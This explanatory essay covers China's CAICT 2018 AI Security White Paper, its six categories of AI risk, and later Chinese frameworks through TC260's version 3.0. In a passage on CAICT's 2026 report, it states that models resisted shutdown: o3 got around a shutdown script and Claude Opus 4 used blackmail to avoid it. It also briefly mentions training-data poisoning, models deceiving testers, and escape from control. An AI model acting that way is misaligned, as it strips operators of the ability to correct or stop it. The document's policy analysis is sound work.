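# CAICT's 2018 AI Security White Paper and its six categories of AI risk

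## What the white paper is and how it defines AI security

The *Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper (2018)* (人工智能安全白皮书（2018年）) is a report by a project team at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It sorts the risks of AI into six categories: network, data, algorithm, information, societal and national security. These categories are part of a broader framework that also covers the use of AI for security work and the management of AI by government and industry.

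Only excerpts of the white paper are available in English. They appear in *Translation* (2019) by DigiChina, a Stanford-hosted project on Chinese technology policy, which dates it to 21 February 2019. The excerpts cover the passage on what AI security means, the outline of the risk categories with a sentence or so on each risk, and the eight recommendations at the end. They omit the opening section on the theory and history of AI and everything between part I and part V, including the detailed chapter on risks. An English reader therefore has a definition of algorithm security, for example, but none of the cases or reasoning behind it.

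CAICT's *人工智能数据安全白皮书* (2019), a white paper on AI and data security which the same project team published in August 2019, opens with a one-paragraph summary of the 2018 scheme. The summary confirms the Chinese names of the applications and management measures. Its list of risks differs slightly from the 2018 text. It keeps network, data, algorithm and information security as a group, but then refers to challenges to political, military and societal security, where the 2018 text has "societal" and "national".

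### Authorship, date and standing

The bibliography of a later Chinese book on AI security, QQ阅读's *人工智能安全(精装版)*, lists CAICT's security research institute as the white paper's author and 18 September 2018 as its date. In the Chinese citation format, that date refers to the online document, so it may be the date CAICT posted the file, not the date of a public launch.

The release date also fell in the middle of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which ran from 17 to 19 September with MIIT among its hosts, according to *China's top leadership endorses artificial intelligence* (USITO, 2018). The date is the only link between the two, and the coverage does not support a launch at the conference. On 18 September, a forum there issued a Shanghai Initiative on the safe development of AI. *Security paramount in AI field* (He, 2018) reported the initiative's demands on privacy,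 liability and military misuse without mentioning a CAICT paper. *憧憬人工智能的未来 不能忽视硬币的另一面* (沈, 2018), a longer article on the forum in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily*, does not mention one either, although its topics (leaks of private data, black-box algorithms, unemployment) were close to the white paper's.

A CAICT white paper is advice and has no legal force. The 2018 paper presents its definition of AI security as what "the project team believes", and its last part consists of suggestions. But CAICT is close to the regulator. Triolo and Stix, in *Online Symposium*, DigiChina's collection of comments on the white paper, call CAICT "a key Chinese government technology think tank". 魏, 魏 and colleagues (2020) wrote CAICT's AI security framework, *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）*, under the guidance of MIIT's cybersecurity bureau, together with Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360 and others. According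 to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a translation in a newsletter on Chinese AI, the four people who wrote a 2025 CAICT report on AI governance had ties to CAICT, an industry alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security.

CAICT now also runs tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a call for Chinese companies to register their models for assessment in June and July 2026, with certificates and public results to follow. The 2018 paper shows how experts near the ministry divided up AI security. CAICT's testing does not make that division policy, and the ministry remained free to choose a different one.

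### "Security" or "safety"

The Chinese title uses the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security." In English, "safety" usually concerns accidents and malfunctions, while "security" usually concerns attacks and deliberate threats. Chinese writers can use *anquan* without specifying which they mean, and CAICT often does.

CAICT's 2019 data security paper, for example, lists two cases under the single heading of abnormal data during operation. In one, researchers at the University of Leuven designed a printed pattern that let a person evade an AI video surveillance system. In the other, Tesla's driver-assistance system failed to recognise a white truck against a blue sky, and a fatal crash followed. An English-speaking engineer would probably give the first case to a security team and the second to a safety team. CAICT treats both as *anquan* problems with the same technical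 cause, an input that the model handles wrongly.

Translators have rendered the term in different ways. DigiChina used "security" in the title and most of the text, but wrote of the "safe and steady development of AI" and of "safety supervision pilots" for self-driving cars and household robots. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated a different Chinese paper, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), using "security" in the title and "AI security and safety standards" in the summary. Triolo and Stix write "security/safety", while ChinAI puts "safety" first.

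*Anquan* can reasonably be translated as either "safety" or "security". "Safety" suits the risks of immature technology, such as algorithms that nobody can explain, while "security" suits backdoors, data theft and threats to the military. Unemployment, which the white paper also counts as a risk, does not fit well under either word. "Security" is now the usual word in the English title, and it does little harm as long as readers do not take it to mean cybersecurity. In the preface to its 2026 report on AI governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT writes that AI *anquan* involves more varied carriers of risk than traditional network and data security and is harder to test.

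### The policy setting of 2017

The white paper followed two government plans. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, and in December MIIT issued a three-year action plan for the AI industry, covering 2018 to 2020. Wang's slide presentation, *What we do to embrace the Intelligence new norm*, lists these two and an "Internet plus AI" plan of May 2016 as China's key AI policies. The two 2017 plans were mainly for growth, with security as one part. As CAICT summarises them, the State Council called for the deep application of AI in public safety, with intelligent systems for monitoring, early warning and control, and for tougher penalties on the misuse of data. MIIT called for the deep application of AI in cybersecurity, and for shared libraries of vulnerabilities, risks and cases. In his letter to the Shanghai conference, USITO reports,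 President Xi Jinping stressed the need to handle new issues that AI raised in law, security, employment, ethics and governance.

### A definition in three parts

The AI Security White Paper bases its definition on both the risks AI creates and its uses in protection. AI creates risk because the technology is immature (its algorithms are hard to explain and depend heavily on data) and because people can use it maliciously. It can also help defend networks, give early warning of trouble in infrastructure and the economy, and improve what Chinese officials call social governance, the management of public order and public services.

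From this the team concluded, in DigiChina's translation, that AI security includes:

1. reducing the immaturity of AI and the risks that malicious uses pose to cyberspace and to society;
2. promoting the deep application of AI in cybersecurity and public safety;
3. establishing a management system for AI security, so that AI develops safely and steadily.

Most English definitions would stop after the reduction of risk, but this one also calls for deep application. That call combines the State Council's phrase about public safety with MIIT's phrase about cybersecurity. CAICT, as a research institute under MIIT, had good reason to write a definition that reflected both plans.

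The definition also lists tasks rather than describing a condition that an AI system could meet, and it sets no level of risk at which a system would count as secure. If the definition is taken literally, a city that installs a better camera network has advanced AI security even if it has done nothing about faults in the cameras' software. CAICT did not argue for using AI for security at the expense of securing AI itself, and in the paper's recommendations it complained that research on AI security lagged behind research on applications. A year later, CAICT reviewed how China handled data security and similarly found that practice leaned towards using AI for security, while research and tools to prevent AI's own data risks had fallen behind.

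### The architecture and its three lists of six

The team used this definition to build what it called an AI security architecture, with three dimensions: security risks, security applications and security management. Risks are the harm that AI does to cyberspace and society. Applications are the uses of AI to protect them. Management means controlling the risks and promoting the applications.

Each dimension has six items, so the paper is easy to misquote. Only the list under "security risks" contains the six categories of AI risk.

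| Dimension | Its six items |
|---|---|
| Security risks | network, data, algorithm, information, societal and national security |
| Security applications | network protection, data management, information censorship, smart security, financial risk control, public opinion monitoring |
| Security management | laws, regulations and policies; standards and specifications; technological methods; security assessments; talent corps; controllable ecology |

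The lists of risks and applications do not match one to one. Network protection corresponds to network risks and data management to data risks, but no listed application addresses opaque or defective algorithms or job losses.

#### The applications

Network protection means using AI to detect intrusions and malware, monitor a network's overall security and warn of threats. Data management means sorting data by sensitivity, preventing leaks and tracing those that occur. These are ordinary cybersecurity products, and the 2019 paper describes several, including a Huawei firewall that detects more than 99% of threats. But CAICT notes that some highly targeted attacks happen only once, so they never yield enough samples to train a model, and that conventional methods still work well against them.

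"Information censorship" is DigiChina's translation of 信息审查, but 审查 can also mean "review" or "examination", and the definition describes helping people carry out "rapid review" of large volumes of harmful online content. CAICT builds such tools itself, and reports that by 2019 its detector for pornographic, terrorist and violent material was more than 97% accurate and 110 times as fast as conventional methods. Baidu's AI-assisted filtering handled 14.54 billion harmful items in the first half of 2018, of which about half were pornographic and a sixth concerned gambling.

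The team defined smart security (智能安防) as a move from passive defence to active judgement and timely warning, without naming a device. In the 2019 paper, CAICT says smart security is controversial in Europe and America because of privacy, and gives the ban on facial recognition in Somerville, Massachusetts, as its example. Cameras that recognise people are evidently a large part of what the term covers.

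Financial risk control means improving credit scoring and helping the authorities supervise transactions. Public opinion monitoring means strengthening the state's ability to follow opinion online, which the team justified by the needs of social governance and national security. Public opinion appears in two of the three lists, because the use of AI in public opinion can endanger the political system, while AI that monitors public opinion protects it. Chinese and Western schemes differ on whether censorship and monitoring belong among the benefits of AI security.

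#### The management measures

Most of the management measures on the list would be familiar in any country. The AI Security White Paper called for laws and policies covering the main fields of use and the most prominent risks, and for international, national and industry standards for security requirements and testing. The technological methods it proposed were systems for supervisors to monitor AI risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies. For security assessment, it recommended developing indicators, tools and platforms, and third parties able to use them. CAICT's 2026 tests of company models are a later example of such assessment.

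The remaining two measures concern China's capacity to build AI. "Talent corps" (人才队伍) means a steady supply of trained people. "Controllable ecology" (可控生态) refers to control over the AI industry's supply chain, not human control of AI systems. The measure consists of research and investment at the industry's bottlenecks. The white paper describes China's AI industry as an inverted triangle, "heavy on applications, light on foundations", and recommends that the country develop its own sensors, chips and basic algorithms to escape a "stranglehold" on the foundations of the technology. On this view, depending on other countries for chips is an AI security problem even if every AI system in use works perfectly. In the same passage, the white paper also recommends importing foreign technology and cooperating with foreign partners.

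## The six categories of risk, defined and tested

The white paper divides its six categories into risks to cyberspace (network, data, algorithm and information security) and risks to the world outside it (societal and national security). DigiChina's translation gives no examples of these risks. CAICT's 2019 data security paper gives examples, but it is about data and often lists them under headings that do not match the 2018 categories.

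### The four risks to cyberspace

**Network security** (网络安全) covers flaws in network infrastructure and learning frameworks, backdoors, and attacks that use AI. A learning framework is a software library, such as Google's TensorFlow, that supplies ready-made parts for building and training models. Products built on a framework can inherit its flaws, and frameworks themselves rely on many outside packages, few of them strictly tested. CAICT reported in 2019 that security teams at 360 and Tencent had repeatedly found flaws in TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch that could let an attacker alter or steal a system's data. According to 魏 and colleagues, 360 disclosed 24 flaws in TensorFlow in September 2020.

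The 2019 paper's example of an attack made with AI is a criminal case from Zhejiang province. Huanqiu reports that the case began when a resident of Shaoxing paid about 1,000 yuan to someone posing online as a friend. Police traced the fraud back through a supply chain. One group stole registration data from websites and sold it in lots of 100,000 sets. Its buyers made software that tried the stolen passwords on other sites. Many sites block automated logins with a CAPTCHA, a distorted image that visitors must read to show they are human. A platform called Kuai'a (快啊) sold the criminals a deep-learning system that read these images.

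According to CAICT, the system was right more than 95% of the time and handled 25.9 billion images, over 3,000 a second, in the three months before police shut it down in 2017. Police arrested 193 suspects across the whole chain, and CAICT calls the case China's first AI crime. The AI worked exactly as its makers intended. The 2019 paper lists the case as data theft, but under the 2018 definitions the attack belongs to network security.

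**Data security** (数据安全) covers bias in training data, tampering with that data, and leaks of private data caused by AI. As an example of bias, CAICT cites the credit-scoring platform ZAML, which judged people by their online behaviour and wrongly marked down immigrants who were not fluent in English. Its example of a leak is the Chinese face-recognition company SenseNets (深网视界), which in February 2019 exposed 6.8 million records on more than 2.5 million people, including identity-card details, face images and GPS locations. CAICT does not describe any attack on a model. The case involves AI because face recognition gave the company a reason to hold the images, and because people cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password.

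Van Horenbeeck, a contributor to DigiChina's symposium on the white paper, objected that it treats privacy only as a matter of disclosure and ignores mass collection and abuse. This criticism is fair to the definition but less fair to the recommendations, which include a personal information law that would draw on the European Union's data protection rules and prevent the excessive use of personal data. In 2019 CAICT made over-collection a separate risk.

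**Algorithm security** (算法安全) covers problems in how an algorithm is designed and how it reaches decisions, including defects in the model and black-box algorithms, whose reasoning nobody can inspect. CAICT says models fail because they learn statistical associations in their data rather than cause and effect. Changing an input too slightly for a person to notice can therefore make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Models can also fail without an attacker, as in the fatal Tesla crash in which the car failed to recognise a white truck.

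Even that case could be classed partly as a data risk, because CAICT blames such failures in part on training data that cover too few situations. Algorithm risks are also hard to separate from network security risks. Huawei's *AI安全白皮书*, a company paper on protecting AI systems from attack, traces the security holes of machine learning to the complexity of its workings and the lack of explanations for them. If Huawei is right, many of the weaknesses that attackers exploit start as algorithm risks. CAICT's risk list also puts biased training data under data security, while its recommendations mention "algorithmic discrimination" alongside black boxes as a problem for algorithm research.

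**Information security** (信息安全) means the security of content, both what AI helps to spread and what smart products and applications show people. An English-speaking engineer would expect the phrase to mean the protection of computer systems, which the white paper covers elsewhere. The simplest case is a convincing fake, such as the forged video of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, that spread quickly on the platform in June 2019. CAICT remarks that the figure's looks, voice and gestures were indistinguishable from a real person's. The harm came from what viewers might believe, and nobody had to break into a system to cause it.

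### Societal and national security

**Societal security** (社会安全) covers structural unemployment, damage to ethics, and injury to people. Structural unemployment is joblessness that persists because workers' skills do not fit the available jobs. A month before the white paper's date, the China Development Research Foundation (2018) described how AI might cause it. AI could eliminate or badly harm millions of jobs and create millions of new ones, but if workers could not adapt their skills, the country would face underemployment and a worse distribution of income.

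DigiChina's translation of this category's definition is hard to follow. Its grammar makes structural unemployment the cause of the other two harms, so that job losses "seriously affect ethics and morality" and may even injure people. The AI Security White Paper more probably means three separate effects of AI, because its recommendations give each a different remedy: clearer legal liability for accidents and personal injury, research institutes and norms for ethics, and changes to education and training for unemployment. The recommendations never suggest that unemployed people cause the injuries. This reading relies on the English text of the recommendations, and the Chinese wording of the definition could still be evidence against it.

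Cussins Newman, another contributor to the symposium, welcomed the category because national authorities often overlook threats of this kind. Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, was warier and thought the Chinese government would probably treat even unemployment as a threat to the regime. The recommendations on jobs do not support this forecast about officials. They propose cutting university places in subjects whose graduates could be replaced by machines, to avoid "graduation into unemployment", and retraining people already in work.

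**National security** (国家安全) covers threats to the military and the political system from the use of AI in military operations, in shaping public opinion and in other fields. On the military threats, Kania quotes passages that DigiChina's excerpts omit. In these, the *AI Security White Paper* warned that AI could build "new-type military strike forces", and that intelligent weapons would make strikes more precise and allow remote control. It also described a new arms race and cited American and Russian efforts, but Kania notes that it did not mention the Chinese military's own large investments.

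CAICT's 2019 paper illustrates the political side with Cambridge Analytica, the British firm that used Facebook data to target political advertising. CAICT states as fact that the firm's false advertisements influenced the American election and the Brexit vote, but gives no measurement of the effect. It classes the affair as misuse of data. Under the 2018 definitions, the affair is also an information risk, because it concerns the spread of content, and a national risk, because it concerns public opinion. Zhong, also writing in the symposium, reads the political half of the definition as covering anything that disrupts the work of the government or the Communist Party. On that reading, even accurate content could count as a risk if it disrupted that work.

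### How risks pass from cyberspace into society

The AI Security White Paper connects the two groups in one sentence. It says that because AI is merging deeply with the real economy, dangers that start in cyberspace will be "more directly transmitted" to social, economic and political life, so AI security also involves societal and national risks.

A faulty image classifier that only produces wrong labels on a researcher's computer can kill someone when it is used in a car. In a bank or a hospital, its mistakes affect people who never chose to use it. Elsewhere, the white paper makes a similar point about companies, arguing that the security of training data and of algorithmic decisions directly affects users' rights and societal security. 魏 and colleagues later extended the argument to the natural environment, where a malfunctioning system at a chemical or nuclear plant could poison soil,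 sea or air.

The claim that one group of risks leads to the other is based on the 2018 text. CAICT's 2019 summary of the scheme links the groups more loosely. It uses the word "risks" (风险) for threats to the first group and "challenges" (挑战) for threats to the second, but joins the two with "and" and attributes both to the limits of the technology and the breadth of its use.

### Three hard cases

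CAICT's 2019 paper describes two ways an attacker can poison the training data of a self-driving car. The attacker can add doctored samples to the training set, which shifts the boundary the model draws between classes of object. Or, if a working model learns from its users, the attacker can feed it false information through that channel until its judgements go wrong. Either attack may cause the car to break traffic rules or crash.

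The tampering is a data risk, the corrupted model is an algorithm risk, and the passenger's injury is a societal security risk. If the attacker got in through a vulnerability in the learning framework, the case also involves network security. The white paper gives no rule for choosing among these categories. Its idea of transmission helps explain how a fault in cyberspace leads to an injured person, but it can't be used to decide between data and algorithm security, because both belong to the cyberspace group.

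A forged video of a politician is harder. Under the 2018 definitions the natural place for it is information security, with national security as the likely victim. The 2019 paper files such forgeries under data, since AI learns to make them from collected data, and says they threaten network, societal and national security. It gives a separate route to each:

- Fake faces and voices can fool the biometric checks that guard buildings and accounts.
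- Forged recordings used for blackmail or as false evidence wear away trust between people.
- False news videos of leaders can mislead the public and set off unrest.

That list of threats omits information security, where a reader of the 2018 paper would have looked first. By 2020 CAICT was discussing forged videos of leaders as a threat to the state and society. The 2019 paper may have classed forgery as a data risk mainly because its subject was data security. Still, CAICT described the same forgery in different ways within about two years, and the 2018 definitions allow all of those descriptions.

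The third case is a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. An example is a news app whose designers want to inform people but train its recommender to maximise the time they spend reading. The data are accurate, the code has no vulnerabilities, and the model predicts very well what will hold each reader's attention. The recommender fills the app with alarming stories because those keep people reading longest.

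Algorithm security is the nearest fit, since choosing a goal is part of design, and CAICT's 2020 framework lists a wrongly defined objective among design errors. But the 2018 definition gives only black boxes and defective models as examples. This recommender could be fully explainable and pass every test against the goal its designers set, and it would do more harm the better it scored. The white paper comes closest to the problem in its recommendation on ethics, which asks for work to "improve the consistency of AI with human values". The team therefore knew of the concern but did not give it a clear place among the risks.

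### Sources of failure and things harmed

These cases point to an objection to the list as a whole. It mixes places where something goes wrong with things that suffer as a result, and a single incident usually has both. The mixture also occurs inside the categories:

| Category | Faults in an AI system | Harm that AI does or helps people do |
|---|---|---|
| Network security | flaws and backdoors in learning frameworks | attacks made with AI |
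| Data security | biased or tampered training data | leaks of private data |
| Algorithm security | design flaws, black boxes, defective models | none named |
| Information security | none named | harmful content and its spread |
| Societal security | none named | unemployment, ethical damage, injury |
| National security | none named | threats to the military and the political system |

Sorting risks by a single principle avoids much of this overlap. *Security and Privacy Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a Chinese survey of the technical research, sorts them by the part of the system where they arise: the sensors that take in data, the preprocessing, the model, or the output. An engineer can usually say which part a given fault belongs to. But unemployment is not a fault in any part of a system, so this scheme would leave it out. CAICT's list covers more, but it probably could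 not do so without some overlap.

The overlap does little harm when the list is used as a checklist, because a ministry would still consider the poisoned car, just under three headings. It is a serious weakness when the list is used to decide which department should answer for an incident, or to count incidents, since two officials could apply the definitions honestly and report different totals.

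A defender of the white paper can reply that the overlap is deliberate because the four cyberspace risks are sources and the other two are consequences, so a case ought to appear once in each group. The sentence on transmission supports this reading, as does the recommendation on standards, which calls for security standards for networks, data, algorithms and the application of smart products, but none for societal or national security. That makes sense if engineers are supposed to stop problems at their source, since a laboratory can test a framework for vulnerabilities but not a country's political system.

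The reply works for the poisoned car and fairly well for the forged video, but less well for privacy. A leak of face images harms the people in them before it leads to anything else, yet the white paper lists it among the origins.

Unemployment is a bigger problem for the reply. When a company replaces its clerks with software, they lose their jobs because the software works, even if there is no hole in the framework, tampered data, defective model or harmful content. Cai (2025), in *人工智能时代的社会保障*, an article on social security in the age of AI, describes the effect as creative destruction, in which the same technology that raises productivity also harms employment and worsens the mismatch between workers and jobs. Improving algorithm security would not prevent this and might speed it up, because employers hand work over more readily to systems they can trust.

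The cyberspace group includes more than malfunctions. The CAPTCHA ring's software worked, and it still counts as a network risk. But the ring was committing a crime, so the white paper can call its use of AI malicious. An employer who automates an office usually breaks no law and means no harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) lists "structure" as a third heading beside accidents and misuse, and job losses from such automation fit better there than under either of the others.

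The white paper's sentence about transmission does contain a cause of unemployment. It describes the merging of AI with the real economy as the channel through which cyberspace risks reach society. For the clerks, that merging causes unemployment directly, without any cyberspace risk. The paper's proposals fit this explanation better than its two-tier scheme does, because all its measures against unemployment concern education and training.

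Some of the military risks also skip the first stage, because they don't require a fault. A rival's precise, remotely controlled weapons, like those of the strike forces in Kania's quotation, threaten China most when they work properly. CAICT's 2019 paper does describe a military risk that starts with a fault, in which disguised data trick an autonomous weapon into starting up or attacking.

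## The white paper's place in Chinese thinking on AI governance

### The eight recommendations

The white paper ends with eight recommendations, all of which DigiChina translated. They cover domestic technology, law and ethics, supervision, standards and testing, cooperation between industries, training, international exchange, and public opinion. Much of this concerns building an AI industry that China controls and its public accepts, and has little connection to the six categories of risk.

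CAICT wanted independence in chips and basic algorithms, as well as platforms where specialists could practise attacking and defending AI systems. To serve the same aims, the training plan called for universities to add AI degrees and for companies to open research centres abroad and acquire foreign teams that held core technology.

The white paper called for a Personal Information Protection Law that would define personal information, protect users' right to know and make data processors more accountable. China enacted a law of that name in 2021. CAICT also wanted the law to divide liability among those who design, make, sell and use an AI product.

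In the passage on ethics, CAICT calls for AI consistent with human values, prosperity shared by the whole society, and the avoidance of an AI arms race between countries. However, in the introduction to the same eight recommendations, it urges China to "firmly grasp the strategic initiative of international competition". The only practical step towards restraint it proposes is a dialogue between the governments of major countries, and it does not propose limits on any weapon.

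CAICT noted that AI products fall under the supervision of several government departments at once. It suggested trial schemes for recommendation systems, self-driving cars, service robots and smart homes, with enough freedom for young industries to mature. Testing would use shared libraries of test samples and a public certification platform. AI companies would work on monitoring and "public opinion management" with public security companies and with cybersecurity companies, which hold databases of vulnerabilities and past incidents.

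CAICT's last recommendation was partly about consumer protection. It called for educating the public about AI-assisted scams, but also for publicity to reduce "social anxiety" after accidents and give the technology a relaxed environment in which to grow. CAICT treated public alarm about a crash mainly as something to manage, though such alarm could be a useful warning that a product is not ready.

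### Other Chinese papers of 2018 and 2019

The white paper was one of several Chinese attempts to say what AI security should include. The Shanghai Initiative, issued on the date given on the white paper, called for risk assessment and oversight of "self-improvement and self-replication of machines", as He reported. CAICT's definitions and recommendations mention neither. Its recommendation on international exchange even encourages research that moves AI from specialised towards general intelligence without mentioning any danger in that step, though the untranslated chapter on risks may discuss one. Some Chinese experts were already worried in 2018 about machines that improve or copy themselves, but CAICT did not make this a separate category of risk.

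Huawei's white paper of October 2018 was much narrower than CAICT's. It covered attacks on models and defenses against them, which a company that sells AI systems can act on, and left out unemployment, public opinion and war. In 2019 a working group of TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the standardization white paper that CSET later translated. It addressed which standards China needed, a question the CAICT team had raised in its recommendation on testing. TC260 later became more important than CAICT in classifying AI risk.

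### How CAICT changed its own scheme

CAICT devoted its August 2019 paper to data security, one of the six categories. The other five appear mostly in the opening summary.

The 2020 framework made a sharper break. 魏 and colleagues limited it to what they called endogenous security (内生安全), meaning risks in AI infrastructure and in design and development, and any loss of control over an application that results directly from those risks. They left harm from misuse to laws and industry regulators. Societal and national security were therefore no longer categories, though the team still described faults spreading into society.

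They arranged risks by the eight stages of a system's life, taken from a draft international standard, instead of by the six headings. At the initial stage, the risk is that the system's purpose breaks the law or offends social ethics. At the design stage, the risks are weak technology and a mistaken objective. Deployment adds the risk of untrustworthy hardware and software, and operation adds the risk of attacks. At retirement, incomplete deletion can leak private data.

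This order is more useful to a company, which can assign each stage to a team. It also covers the news recommender that pursues the wrong goal. But endogenous risk was not kept separate from other risks. The map lists misuse among the dangers of the operating stage, and one of the framework's three worked examples is about deepfakes, where the system usually does exactly what its user wants.

In December 2024 misuse returned in full. 樊's 2024 report for CAICT divides AI security into endogenous risks, which arise in the technology, and derivative risks (衍生安全), which arise in its application. Endogenous risks are sorted by component: data, algorithms and models, software, and infrastructure. Derivative risks are sorted by who suffers:

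- Individuals and organisations face leaks, legal trouble and crime. The report's example is a deepfake fraud in Hong Kong that involved HK$200 million.
- The state and society face false information, threats to political security and changes in employment.
- Humanity as a whole faces the energy use and carbon emissions of training, and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

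The newer list separates the component that fails from the people who are harmed, which removes much of the overlap in the 2018 list. For example, it splits privacy in two. A model that reveals personal details left in its training data has an endogenous problem, while an employee who pastes a trade secret into a chatbot creates a derivative one. The newer list leaves out military uses of AI, which made up half of the 2018 national security category.

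樊's report describes derivative problems, including the replacement of workers, as endogenous risks that "extend further" once people use the technology. This repeats the 2018 white paper's idea of transmission, which also fits unemployment poorly, because software can replace workers even when it works as intended.

CAICT kept the two classes in 2026 but added models' resistance to shutdown to the endogenous risks. 樊's January 2026 report for CAICT cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model got around a shutdown script in 7 of 100 tests despite instructions to allow the shutdown. It also cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid being shut down in 84% of runs. A model that resists its operators is a different kind of problem from the black boxes and defective models of 2018, because making it more capable may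 make the resistance more effective.

### TC260's framework, 2024 to 2026

The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, published on 9 September 2024, is now the most prominent Chinese scheme. It comes from TC260, which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The framework divides risks into two classes, inherent risks and application risks. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, lists the domains of application as network, real-world, cognitive and ethical.

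Version 1.0 also included a scenario that did not clearly fit any of CAICT's six categories. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 would not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The Shanghai Initiative had mentioned self-replication six years earlier.

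TC260 released version 2.0 in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in it and finds that the sections on open models, social effects and catastrophic risks changed most. TC260 warned that a flaw in an open model could pass into every product built on it, but proposed only to assess such flaws more thoroughly. It also predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour, after referring vaguely in version 1.0 to changing "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education".

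TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 also warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping such material out of training data. It suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations to guard against loss of control. A new grading scheme ranks risks by how intelligent a system is, what it does and how widely people use it. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European standards project in China, the technical advice follows the stages of a system's life. CAICT had mapped risks in the same order in 2020.

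The table shows roughly where the six categories went. The fit is loose, because the later schemes sort by different principles.

| 2018 category | CAICT, December 2024 | TC260 1.0, September 2024 | TC260 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | endogenous: software, infrastructure | inherent: systems; application: network | the same, with more on flaws that spread through open models |
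| Data | endogenous: data; derivative: leaks through use | inherent: data | inherent: data |
| Algorithm | endogenous: algorithms and models | inherent: models and algorithms | inherent: models and algorithms |
| Information | derivative: false and harmful content | application: network, cognitive | application: information content |
| Societal | derivative: employment, crime, ethics | application: real-world, ethical | derivative: employment, ethics, emotional dependence |
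| National | derivative: public opinion, political security | no class of its own | no class of its own |
| Hard to place in the six | energy use; nuclear and biochemical misuse | weapons misuse; loss of control | weapons knowledge; loss of control |

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two CAC-linked bodies among the framework's authors, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's data and technology centre. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that version 1.0 dealt with inherent and application risks, version 2.0 added derivative risks such as those to employment, and version 3.0 turned to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

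TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) traces each of the three classes of risk to a different source. Inherent risks come from defects in models, algorithms, data or computing facilities. Application risks come from mistaken, excessive or malicious use. Derivative risks come from AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and include the possibility that humans lose control of it. This version avoids the main weakness of the 2018 scheme and of CAICT's 2024 revision because a harm such as job loss no longer has to begin as a technical fault.

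The old network security category is divided between inherent risks, which include vulnerable frameworks and chips, and application risks, which include attacks made with AI. A separate section on agents covers stolen credentials, hijacked goals, poisoned tools and corrupted memory. Another covers robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, where a model's false output can injure someone.

Some cases are still hard to classify. TC260's inherent risks include a model that breaks rules or deceives its testers, its application risks include an agent that starts a cyberattack in pursuit of a legitimate task, and its derivative risks include escape from human control. A single agent could do all three, so an inspector who counts incidents could put it in more than one category, as with the poisoned self-driving car.

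### What the binding rules cover

TC260's framework is not binding, but Wen expects regulators to use version 3.0 as a benchmark. Sheehan and Singer think China turns such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States does. TC260 had a draft plan for standards ready four months after version 1.0, and standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025.

Binding rules have concentrated on what the white paper called information security. Sheehan and Singer identify control of politically sensitive content as the main reason for these rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Providers must file their algorithms or products with the authorities and carry out security assessments. These duties apply most clearly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. 樊's 2024 report counted nearly 2,500 filed algorithms for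 synthetic media and 252 filed generative AI products as of November 2024, with another 57 registered.

According to 樊's 2026 report, a company must complete its assessment and filing before launching a generative AI service. It must then label the output both visibly and in the file's data. 樊 still finds a lot of unlabelled AI content on short-video platforms, and says that compression and editing often destroy the hidden label. The CAC has also drafted rules for AI companions that would extend regulation to emotional dependence, a harm to individuals that the 2018 definitions do not mention.

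The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains an article on AI for the first time. The article commits the state to supporting research on algorithms and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethical norms, risk monitoring and supervision. It also supports using AI to protect networks. Like CAICT's 2018 definition, the article treats security both as a limit on AI and as a use for it. It sets out general aims and gives AI companies few precise duties.

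China's rules for AI agents increasingly address technical risks. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that list data poisoning, algorithm manipulation, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control". The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and reverse improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

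Testing is still weak in areas where the white paper wanted it to be strong. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, says in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks routine professional tests for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. The white paper listed the first two among its data and network risks in 2018.

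### Influence or a shared vocabulary

CAICT's 2019 paper on data security, written by the same team, clearly builds on the white paper. There is little evidence that the white paper influenced anything later.

In 2020, two years after CAICT published an "AI security architecture" in the white paper, 魏 and colleagues at the institute wrote that nobody in the world had yet proposed an AI security framework. They probably meant a practical guide for companies, which the white paper was not, but they also did not present their work as its continuation. The preface to 樊's 2026 CAICT report names four of the institute's earlier publications as its foundations, dated between 2021 and 2024, and does not include the white paper.

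CAICT paired endogenous with derivative risks in December 2024, TC260 added a derivative class nine months later, and President Xi Jinping spoke of "intrinsic and derivative risks" in July 2026. Given this order, TC260 may have taken the term from CAICT, although both could have found it elsewhere. If TC260 did borrow it, the source was CAICT's later work, because the 2018 white paper did not use this pair to sort its risks.

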